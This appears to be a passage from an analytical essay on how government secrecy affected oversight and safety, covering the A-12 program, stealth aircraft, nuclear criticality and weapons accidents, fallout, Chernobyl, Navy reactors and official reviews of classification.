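Secrecy also hid the program's finances from the people whose job was to check them. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, recalls working in the Pentagon office that reviewed spending on large contracts. The office often spotted problems before the armed services reported them, but it could not examine the A-12 because the program was so highly classified.

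The office got access on March 26, 1990, more than two years after the Navy signed the contract. Gary Christle, its head, compared the contractors' monthly reports with records from earlier aircraft. Within a day or two, he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. He told investigators that the problems were easy to see in the data.

But others had already warned of problems. The table draws on the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) and on Air & Space Forces Magazine.

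| Date | Who gave the warning | Expected cost above the ceiling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | $200 million | The program manager reported a lower estimate |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million | The comptroller's office withdrew the warning after the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's head of acquisition disagreed |
| March 1990 | Christle | $1 billion | The head of acquisition relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors |
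| June 1990 | The contractors | More than they could absorb | The Navy opened an inquiry |

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney heard about possible overruns in two briefings in March and April 1990, but nobody presented the overruns as urgent. On April 26 he told Congress that the program would continue. The Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion on May 31, one day before the contractors admitted that they could not meet the contract.

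Secrecy therefore can't be the main reason that senior officials failed to act, and managers of an open program can fail in the same way. The Navy analyst had access to the figures, but the program manager used a lower number. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. In May 1990 an admiral who knew that costs were likely to exceed the ceiling decided not to tell the Navy's head of acquisition because he wanted to have a solution first.

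But secrecy made the warnings easier to dismiss. John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, respected Christle but called him a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new only because the security rules had kept him out. If Christle's office had followed the program since 1988, Betti would have had less reason to trust the contractors over his own analyst. Abba worked for Christle and admired him, so his account is not neutral, but the inspector general confirms that Christle had no earlier access and that Betti accepted the contractors' assurances too readily.

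The security rules also gave a contractor control over government inspectors' notes. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and, as the rules required, left their notes there for a security review. The company lost one set and then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. Aviation Week (1990) reported other cases from the official inquiries in which special-access restrictions had hindered or blocked oversight by senior officials.

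Auditors had similar trouble elsewhere. *Special Access Programs*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, describes difficulty getting auditors cleared in time. Less inspection did not always mean better security. GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) found that Lockheed managed the documents of one such program poorly, while its system for ordinary classified documents, which government inspectors checked twice a year, worked well. Northrop did better, and GAO's *Information Security* (1987) judged that its records for the stealth bomber were accurate.

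The light oversight that may have helped the F-117 also gave the A-12's managers more time to hide their failure. The projects probably turned out differently because of their people and contracts. Lockheed had an experienced team and had already flown a prototype before it built the F-117, whereas the A-12's contractors had promised a difficult aircraft at a fixed price and had reasons to conceal bad news. A government can't be sure in advance whether a project it exempts from outside checks will turn out like the F-117 or the A-12.

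### How long the lead lasted

The F-117 entered service in 1983, and no rival had a comparable aircraft in service until China's J-20 in 2017. Russia's Su-57 followed in 2020. The US lead of about 34 years over China and 37 over Russia was far longer than its lead in nuclear weapons, but secrecy probably explains only a small part of it.

The Soviet Union learned of American stealth work by 1975, within a year of the first studies, from trade magazines such as Aviation Week. Later leaks were less useful because the press mixed facts with guesses. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from five square meters to a millionth of a square meter, so Soviet analysts could not tell how well its stealth worked.

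The Pentagon did not want to hide everything, since a weapon can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Deterrence was one advantage of announcing the stealth program in 1980, eight years before showing the F-117. Soviet strategists had also begun to argue that stealth and precision weapons would transform warfare. American analysts read this work and came to understand their own country's technology better.

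Manufacturing was probably a bigger obstacle for rivals than missing information. Builders had to make the panels with unusual precision, and the radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, said that the Soviet Union could not have copied an earlier Lockheed aircraft, the SR-71, even from its blueprints, because it could not work titanium well enough. He had an interest in praising his own factory, but Soviet shipyards had similar trouble building quiet submarines. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Russia with little money for new aircraft.

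A Yugoslav missile shot down an F-117 in March 1999, and pieces of the wreckage reportedly reached Russia and China. China's first stealth fighter entered service 18 years after the crash. By comparison, Germany started delivering its own microwave radar about a year and a half after it captured a British magnetron in World War II.

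## Accident records and what secrecy did to safety knowledge

Secrecy hid the A-12's rising costs from the officials whose job was to check them. In nuclear work, it sometimes hid physical dangers from the people closest to them. Accident records often show whether anyone knew of a danger beforehand and whether a warning reached the people who needed it.

### Oak Ridge in 1944

In 1944, workers at the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee were learning to separate uranium-235 for the first atomic bombs. If too much of it collects in one place, a chain reaction starts by itself, which specialists call a criticality accident. The reaction gives off a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby, though outside a bomb it rarely causes a large explosion.

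Because of the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, most of the staff did not know what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. His colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there, over the Army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

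The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much at once. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more likely to split uranium, so uranium in solution can start a chain reaction with a small fraction of that amount. Physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but security rules kept them from discussing it with Oak Ridge.

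Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe amounts of uranium, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found more hazards than Segrè had. Workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall, and nobody had considered the two rooms together. A colonel wanted him to hand over a list of rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers designed the next plant to prevent any single stuck valve from causing a dangerous buildup.

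Feynman told this story about 30 years later in an entertaining lecture, and his claim that the plant would have blown up is probably exaggerated. The Nuclear Museum confirms that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers with safe storage. Secrecy was only one reason for the ignorance. Engineers had to design the wartime plants before anyone had enough enriched uranium or plutonium for experiments, according to a history by the Los Alamos specialist Hugh Paxton, reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997). At Hanford, they allowed generous margins to make up for this. But the theory that Feynman brought to Oak Ridge already existed, and secrecy had kept it from the plant.

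Feynman saw that secrecy also slowed work. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on. They then finished nine problems in three months and invented a way to correct errors without stopping a calculation. Feynman had also just replaced the group's distracted leader, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

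After the war, the nuclear sites shared much more of what they knew about criticality. In early 1946 an Oak Ridge team went to Los Alamos and used small blocks of uranium compound to imitate the buildups that might occur in its own plant. Los Alamos later worked out a general rule for storing weapon parts. The rule was wrong, though it erred on the safe side, and measurements from Oak Ridge exposed the error and helped another specialist correct it. Specialists from four sites wrote a joint manual, *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956), which the Atomic Energy Commission first issued as a classified report and published openly the next year. By 1967 Los Alamos National Laboratory had a review describing 34 accidental power surges and their causes.

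Knowledge did not prevent every accident. Two Los Alamos scientists who understood the danger better than almost anyone had fatal accidents in 1945 and 1946 while experimenting by hand with a ball of plutonium. After the second death, the laboratory began running such experiments by remote control. At Oak Ridge in 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum and irradiated eight workers, who survived.

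A joint American and Russian review in 2000 counted 22 criticality accidents in the world's processing plants, 13 of them in the Soviet Union or Russia and seven in the United States. American trainers could not learn from most of the Soviet accidents for decades, and Schlesser's manual added them only in its 1997 revision. Soviet specialists could read the American reviews, so missing information can't fully explain why the Soviet Union had more accidents. The numbers don't account for how much material each country processed.

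### Known faults in American weapons

The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, later concluded in a memo that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. The memo was secret until 2013. In crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the ordinary explosives inside some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

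The engineers who designed the safety devices had to search for the full accident record. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how William Stevens, who took charge of a new safety department at Sandia in 1968, read through the Pentagon's accident reports. The official list at the time had 13 serious accidents. A study for Sandia soon found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant accidents or incidents since 1950, although many of these were minor.

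In 1968 the Pentagon also set a safety standard for every nuclear weapon in the American stockpile. The chance that a fire, crash or other accident would cause a nuclear explosion should be no more than one in a million. By 1972 Sandia had designed a system to meet this standard. Some of its switches close only in response to a coded signal or the motion of a real flight, and another part fails harmlessly in a fire. Older weapons without this system stayed in service. The next table, based on *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US* and the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), covers the campaign to fix or retire them.

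| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973–74 | Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's head of weapon development, reviews the stockpile, and he and Glenn Fowler warn the Atomic Energy Commission |
| 1980 | A bomber carrying nuclear missiles catches fire in North Dakota, and a missile explodes in its silo in Arkansas |
| 1984 | The government begins to modify older weapons |
| 1985 and 1988 | Two official panels criticize the delays |
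| 1989 | Peurifoy briefs Senator John Glenn, who takes the matter to the Secretary of Energy |
| 1990 | The Washington Post reports the faults, and the Pentagon takes one missile, the SRAM-A, off its alert bombers |

The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* recounts that Peurifoy and Fowler brought circuit boards burned in weapons accidents to their briefings. Sandia eventually briefed more than 5,000 people, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a group critical of the weapons program. Secrecy can't be the main reason for the delay, because the officials with the power to act had clearances and had heard the warning.

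The 1990 congressional report, by a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, was concerned that serious problems had gone "unattended" for at least a decade, and mostly blamed priorities. The armed services wanted light, powerful warheads, and money for improvements went first to new weapons. A safer explosive, for example, makes a warhead heavier because it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. The service that would use a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. According to the National Security Archive, a history by Stevens also describes military and civilian organizations with conflicting priorities.

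But secrecy protected those priorities from outside pressure. Residents near bomber bases did not know about the fault and could not complain, and most members of Congress could not ask about it. The Pentagon took the SRAM-A off alert only after a senator and a newspaper became involved. We can't tell how much the publicity mattered, because a safety review of the missile was already under way. Officials could also act quickly in secret, and the Drell panel praised their rapid repair of a serious fault in nuclear artillery shells.

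The panel wanted "red teams" to look for faults in each weapon. A red team would include no one from the team developing that weapon, and it could take unresolved disputes to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted designers to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than requiring critics to prove that it was dangerous.

None of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion. The weapons scientist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called this part of the record "perfect" in 1990. It is reassuring, but it is very weak evidence that the weapons met the 1968 standard. If each serious accident had a chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 32 accidents without one would be

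(1 − *p*)³².

With *p* at 2%, which is 20,000 times the permitted risk, the United States would still have had a 52% chance of a perfect record. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because some of the 32 accidents involved only weapons without their nuclear core installed, which could not have exploded that way.

The end of the Cold War probably did more to remove the faulty weapons than any safety argument. By the mid-1990s the government had retired many of the older types. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that these retirements had resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns.

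### Fallout and radiation experiments

Unlike weapons engineers, people who lived downwind of nuclear tests were outside the system that held the secrets. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat and on inhabited islands, which the Navy did not begin to evacuate until about two days later. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September. The Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955 to publish a detailed account of the danger from fallout.

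It had one good reason for caution, since fallout contains clues to a bomb's design. But the ash had already reached Japan on the boat. Japanese scientists analyzed it and published their results, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat used to work out how the bomb had produced most of its energy. By then, secrecy mainly kept the public from learning about the hazard.

Tests in Nevada spread radioactive iodine across much of the United States. The iodine settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. After fallout fogged Kodak's film in 1951, the commission began giving film manufacturers advance notice of tests, but it gave parents and dairy farmers no similar warning.

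Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Most such cancers are treatable. Secrecy is responsible only for the cases that a warning would have prevented. Nobody knows how many families would have acted on a warning, but the number of preventable cases could be large. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so families could have avoided much of the dose by giving children powdered milk for a few weeks.

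The silence also made later assurances harder to believe. Quist thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout was probably a significant reason the commission lost credibility with the public.

In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed a committee to investigate the government's radiation experiments on people. In its 1995 report, the committee identified about 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974. In the best-known case, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 without their informed consent. Science Musings (1994), a newspaper column, calls the patients "supposedly terminally-ill", and some lived for decades.

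The plutonium experiments had a safety purpose. Doctors wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, so that they could estimate workers' exposure from urine samples. But the committee found that officials kept some of the experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, although national security did not require the secrecy. A 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission gave the same reasons for classifying documents on human experiments.

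The committee found that uranium miners suffered some of the worst harm. Radon gas in the mines causes lung cancer, and government doctors studying the miners knew the levels were hazardous. The government neither required the mines to install enough ventilation nor adequately warned the miners, and at least several hundred died. Classification explains little of this, since the doctors needed the mine owners' permission to enter the mines and agreed not to alarm the workers. People in an open program can also withhold a warning when giving it would hurt their own interests.

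Secrecy could hinder safety work many years later, because distrust lasted even after the records came out. An advisory panel concluded in the Department of Energy's *Responsible Openness* (1997) that decades of secrecy had created "enormous suspicion". It warned that the department would find it harder to choose sites for radioactive waste or move dangerous material through towns, because people would suspect it of hiding risks and past accidents.

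### Kyshtym, Leningrad and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union hid accidents more completely. On September 29, 1957, a chemical explosion destroyed a tank of liquid radioactive waste at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, the instruments had not alerted the staff, and the waste had dried out and heated up. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the plant's city did not appear on maps.

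Officials moved about 1,000 people out of the nearest villages within about ten days, and about 10,000 more over the next two years, without telling them why. Some ate contaminated food before they were moved. Hurry and poor instruments are enough to explain the explosion, so the clearest harm from secrecy came afterwards.

Secrecy also kept other countries from learning from the accident. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. The CIA had received reports of the accident years earlier but had not published them. Scientists at Oak Ridge then reconstructed it from Soviet papers on contaminated lakes and from maps that no longer showed some villages. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989. Around 1990, American engineers seriously examined whether waste tanks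 at Hanford could also explode.

Missing safety information contributed more directly to the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The plant used RBMK reactors, which could become unstable at low power with most of their control rods pulled out. Control rods slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In November 1975, power surged in part of an RBMK near Leningrad as operators restarted it, and some of the fuel melted. Investigators recommended design changes, but the plants had made only some of them by 1986.

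Chernobyl's operators never received a proper account of the Leningrad accident, partly because the Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the ministry for electric power.

In 1983, tests in Lithuania exposed another fault. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so a rod entering the reactor from the fully withdrawn position could briefly raise the power at the bottom before reducing it. The designers told the other plants about the problem and said they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but they never put the limit into the operating instructions.

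On April 26, 1986, Chernobyl's operators were running an electrical test at low power with too few control rods in the reactor. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the descending rods probably added to a surge that destroyed the reactor. About 30 people died within a few months.

Soviet officials blamed the operators, and an international advisory group largely accepted their account in 1986. The group revised its verdict in 1992, after Soviet specialists had released more information, and put much more weight on the reactor's design. The operators had known that they should keep a minimum number of rods in the reactor, but their instructions treated this mainly as a way to spread the power evenly. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might not work safely without those rods. They also had no convenient display of how many rods were in the reactor.

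The 1992 report still criticized the operators for breaking some rules and for going ahead with the test after conditions no longer matched the plan. But it found that some of their supposed violations, such as running for a long time at low power, had not been against the rules. It also blamed poor exchange of safety information between plants, and between operators and designers.

A better warning might well have prevented the accident. The operators had little reason to take extra risks for a routine test, and could have shut the reactor down earlier if they had known what the button might do. Formal classification is less clearly to blame. The RBMK's designers came from the secret weapons program and had its habits, but they also had reputations to protect. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who led the scientific work on the reactor, was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The faults were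 an example of what Kantrowitz called "cherished" errors.

As in Nevada, silence after the accident did further harm. Soviet officials were slow to warn people about radioactive iodine in milk, which caused many of the thousands of thyroid cancers among children in the region.

The accident also drew attention to secret reactors in the United States. The Energy Department asked the National Academy of Sciences to study its weapons plants, and a House panel found safety deficiencies at three of the main ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. A department official conceded that oversight had not always been aggressive enough. In 1988 a congressional hearing revealed a memo by Du Pont, which ran the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina. The memo listed 30 serious incidents unknown to the public, some about 30 years old.

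### A secret program with a good record

The US Navy has kept its reactor designs secret since the 1950s, and its safety record is among the best in the nuclear industry. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The Navy reports that its reactors have since run for a combined 7,000-plus years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

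Most of these figures come from the program itself, but outsiders with clearances have checked parts of it. In 1991 Congress's auditors, who had often criticized the Energy Department's other nuclear sites, found no significant deficiencies in safety practices at the Navy's reactor laboratories and training sites.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program for over 30 years, made every operator study how a reactor works as well as how to run it. Feynman had argued for the same approach to the colonel at Oak Ridge. Submarine captains and Rickover's own representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported problems directly to him. The civilian committee that advised the government on the safety of commercial reactors also reviewed the Navy's designs.

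The program also studied other organizations' accidents. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* reported that the Navy had taught more than 5,000 of its nuclear staff about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Although NASA worked far more openly than the Navy, the board thought the agency had learned less from *Challenger* than it should have. The board also admired how naval managers asked for dissenting opinions and questioned a proposal themselves if nobody else did.

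The Navy could learn from its own disasters without explaining them to the public. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe leaked and the reactor shut down, leaving it without enough power to surface. The Navy then changed its rules for building submarines and restarting their reactors. It has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received all the safety changes. The Navy kept most of the *Thresher* inquiry records from the public until a lawsuit led to their release starting in 2020.

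Secrecy did not cause this good record. The Soviet Navy was at least as secretive, and its record was terrible. The submarine *K-19* had no proper backup cooling system, so when its reactor cooling system leaked in 1961, the crew had to improvise one in a highly radioactive compartment, and eight men died within weeks. In 1985 a submarine reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten. The American program had plenty of money, carefully chosen staff and a cautious design that it changed slowly. Its record shows that a secret program can be safe when its managers have the resources and want to hear bad news.

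### Sharing safety technology with a rival

A country may also want its rival to have better safety technology, since an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion could start a war. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. American officials decided to let the Soviet Union know about the idea, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described it in general terms at a public conference.

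This disclosure did little harm. The idea that a weapon should need a code reveals nothing about how the weapon works, and Soviet engineers could design their own lock. Soviet leaders already wanted tight control of their weapons, so the American hint may not have changed much.

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues from four cases that more advanced safety systems are harder to share. The United States shared basic safety methods with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. It withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared them with Russia between 1994 and 2007.

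Engineers build a modern lock deep into a weapon, so a foreign specialist can't explain how to install one without learning something about the weapon around it. Explaining how the lock resists tampering may also show how to defeat the specialist's own locks. Written instructions are rarely enough, so the two sides' engineers have to solve problems together. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes the argument that this takes a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

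American and Russian weapons scientists built some of that trust by visiting each other's laboratories after the Soviet Union collapsed. Similar contacts with Chinese scientists broke down in the late 1990s, when American politicians accused China of stealing weapons secrets. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. The United States had much better relations with Russia in the 1990s than with the Soviet Union in 1962, and Russia was short of money and willing to accept help. Pakistan's weapons also raised legal problems, because a treaty forbids the United States to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. But Ding's explanation, unlike politics alone, accounts for why the United States could share a safety idea with its main enemy in 1962,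 within weeks of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Who could act on a warning

Industries also fail to pass on warnings that no secrecy law stops them from sharing. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to turn off emergency cooling too soon. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor wrote memos urging it to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with another of its reactors and about half of the core melted.

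American power companies responded by creating an institute to inspect plants and circulate reports of accidents and near misses. A retired naval officer, the first captain of the *Nautilus*, ran it. The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential because its founders thought managers would be more candid in private. Safety information can therefore spread widely among operators without becoming public. A secret program could do the same if it cleared all its operators to read the reports.

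Someone with authority also has to act on the information. Rickover could order a fix himself, whereas Peurifoy spent 16 years persuading people who had other priorities. The Drell panel's red teams would have given someone like Peurifoy a direct route to the officials in charge. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) similarly recommends that nuclear-armed states hold regular, independent internal reviews of their weapons' safety and tell others more about their safeguards.

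Internal reviewers are less likely to protect people outside the program. The Navy's officers lived beside their reactors, so they had strong reasons to take warnings seriously. The officials who decided what to tell dairy farmers in Utah or villagers in the Urals faced less risk themselves and had an embarrassing program to defend. The farmers and villagers needed public information about the hazard, but not the design of a bomb. The Navy separates the two by publishing annual figures on its workers' radiation doses and the radioactivity it releases, while keeping its reactor designs secret.

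## What official reviews of secrecy concluded

From 1945 to 1997, at least seven official or officially sponsored groups reviewed how much the US government should keep secret. All of them either wanted officials to classify less or warned against new restrictions. Many of the reviewers had clearances and could question the people who ran secret programs. They were experts, but most of them gave opinions without measuring anything.

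### How long secrets last

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had asked for more freedom, and its contractors wanted to release their wartime reports, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. In early November 1945, General Groves asked his adviser Richard Tolman to draft a policy. The Tolman Committee, which included Oppenheimer and other leading scientists, first met on November 13 and sent Groves a report four days later.

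The Tolman Committee accepted close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would badly weaken the country over about twenty years. Its reasons for keeping information secret, as Quist lists them, were that release might harm military security, the American position in international talks, or the government's patents. In August 1946 the senior scientists who applied the policy went further, telling Groves that nobody could keep facts of nature secret for long and that trying to do so for even a year or two was bad for the country.

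In the same year, a State Department committee that included Groves wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The committee thought the information that the United States would have to reveal in negotiations might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five.

The best-known estimate of how long secrets last comes from the Defense Science Board's 1970 task force. Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its nine members included Edward Teller and the fusion physicist Marshall Rosenbluth. They advised the Pentagon not to rely on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. They wrote that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, but elsewhere they called even five years unlikely. They didn't list any secrets or say when rivals had learned them.

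One year is too short as a general estimate of how long secrets last. The hydrogen bomb's design seems to have stayed secret for several years, and differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. One year is still a prudent assumption for planning, because a government that counts on a longer lead may be caught unprepared.

The answer also depends on who the rival is. Teller repeated the one-year figure in *The Secrecy Charade*, a 1982 essay in *Reason*, but he was writing about the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists and spies. In 1997 the Department of Energy's openness panel warned that nuclear weapon designs do not become harmless with age. The oldest designs are the simplest, so they may be the most useful to a country trying to build its first bomb.

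### Open research and secret blueprints

The 1970 task force wanted the Pentagon to leave basic research and most early development open. Secrecy would usually begin in later development and be strictest near the "blueprint" stage, when spending rises and engineers settle the details of production. Officials could relax it once the weapon was in service and many people knew about it. They would have to give a written justification for each decision to classify and set an end date, normally within one to five years.

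The task force thought that these changes could cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90% and that officials would then protect the rest better. It did not explain how it reached that figure.

The reason for the rule is that scientists elsewhere will probably discover a law of nature for themselves, while manufacturing skill takes long practice to acquire. A panel under former Cornell president Dale Corson made a similar distinction in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel worried more about a foreign visitor who spent months working in an American laboratory than about published papers, because people learn practical techniques mainly by using them.

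The case histories partly support this. The Soviet Union had a stolen design for the plutonium bomb and Germany had a captured magnetron, but neither could quickly produce a working version of its own. But if know-how is that hard to copy, classifying it may add less protection than the reviewers assumed.

The rule fits cryptography poorly. A specialist could explain differential cryptanalysis in a few pages, yet the NSA had good reason to keep it secret. The Corson panel treated cryptography as a special case. Researchers in that field had agreed to let the NSA see their papers before publication, and the panel doubted that this arrangement would work in most other fields.

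For universities, the National Academies proposed four conditions, all of which a technology would have to meet before the government restricted research on it:

- The technology is advancing fast, and discoveries in it soon lead to applications.
- It has a direct military use, or it has both civilian and military uses and the research involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
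- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research in microelectronics might meet all four criteria. Even then, the panel preferred limited agreements to classification where possible. Under such an agreement, an agency could exclude citizens of certain countries from a project and take 60 days to comment on a paper, but the university would still decide whether to publish.

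Both groups made an exception for the weaknesses of weapons already in use. The 1970 task force added that secrecy must not stop people from recognizing a weakness or fixing it. Germany had made this mistake with Window, the foil that jammed its radar.

### The warning about special access

The task force also thought special access rules were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs", because they limit how many capable people can contribute. It had examined only one such program, Eighth Card, which worked on high-powered lasers. It concluded that the Pentagon should never have applied special access to Eighth Card, but did not describe what had gone wrong.

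The members thought such rules had been more workable during the Second World War, when most of the best scientists were doing secret research full time, so even a tightly restricted project could find people with different ideas. By 1970 many of the best technologists had little or no connection to military work. Quist gives much the same explanation for the success of the Manhattan Project.

The history of stealth aircraft partly supports the warning. Special access kept useful knowledge from the A-12's contractors for a time, but it did not stop Lockheed from building Have Blue quickly.

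The task force also worried about recruitment. One member predicted that American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre" if the trends of 1970 continued for another decade. American companies designed the first stealth aircraft within that decade, which counts against the prediction, although the trends may not have continued.

### Did the released fields speed up?

The task force's main evidence that secrecy slows research was a short list of fields that had done well when research was open. The task force claimed only that releasing information had "probably" helped them.

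Its first example was the 1946 release of wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, which it credited with greatly increasing the American lead in both. But some important microwave discoveries came before most of the Radiation Laboratory's volumes were published. In computing, the plans of ENIAC's designers helped British researchers first, so openness probably sped up the field without immediately increasing the American lead.

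The second example was civil nuclear reactors, which advanced quickly after the releases of information in the mid-1950s. New ownership rules and subsidies arrived at about the same time, so not all of the progress can be attributed to the releases.

The third was the transistor, which Bell's engineers had developed in essentially open research, so there was no release to study. The task force doubted that the technology would have developed so well in secret, and the Corson panel also credited openness for American superiority in electronics. Both may have been right, but the armed forces bought many early transistors, and an antitrust lawsuit gave Bell's parent company a reason to license the invention widely.

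The list also leaves out fields that would weaken the argument, which biases it toward the conclusion that openness works. Fusion research made disappointing progress for most of the decade after it was declassified in 1958, as Rosenbluth would have known. Spy satellites advanced quickly in secret.

The task force offered no comparison group, so its list is a weaker test than Gross's study of wartime patents, which had one. The list makes it more plausible that secrecy slowed research, but can't show by how much.

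### Soviet secrecy and one-sided openness

The Corson panel had better access to intelligence than most reviewers. Its members received clearances and three secret briefings, and six of them attended two more at the highest level. The National Academies also commissioned outside research, including *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982) from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often advises the Pentagon.

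The panel agreed with the government that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology, and that some of these losses had damaged national security. But it saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The Soviet Union gained more from buying equipment, spying and illegal trade than from open communication. This finding is useful but incomplete, because getting an idea from a journal leaves less evidence than stealing a machine.

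The panel thought Soviet secrecy was one reason open American science had done so little harm. Soviet researchers could read American papers, but their country's compartmentalization might keep the ideas from reaching weapons designers, who were also cautious about new science.

Supporters of tighter controls also believed that Soviet secrecy held back Soviet technology, but they saw this as a reason for the West to share less. As the National Academies summarized their argument, a closed society finds it hard to develop technology itself, so the Soviet military depended on what it took from the West. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained in 1982 that scientific exchanges had mostly "not been reciprocal" and that the Soviet Union used them to collect military information. Both sides could be partly right if Soviet weapons designers gained a lot from Western machines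 and manufacturing methods but little from physics papers.

Seitz and Wigner warned in 1956 about one-sided disclosure, an objection that applies even if openness speeds up American research. Yet by 1970 Seitz was chairing a task force that thought the United States might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if it acted alone. The members did not recommend complete openness, because they thought the public and Congress would not accept it.

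The Corson panel answered the objection by arguing that American industry could turn new science into products faster than Soviet industry could. It called this strategy "security by accomplishment". The argument depends on which country uses shared knowledge faster, and the panel admitted it had not settled this. Some analysts had told the panel that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often than the United States did, which might let it adopt new technology sooner. The argument would also be weaker against a rival with better factories than the Soviet Union's.

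### After the Cold War

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, published the first secrecy review in 40 years that Congress had ordered by law. Most of its members were politicians or current and former officials. It concluded mainly that secrecy is a form of regulation and that Congress should limit it by law.

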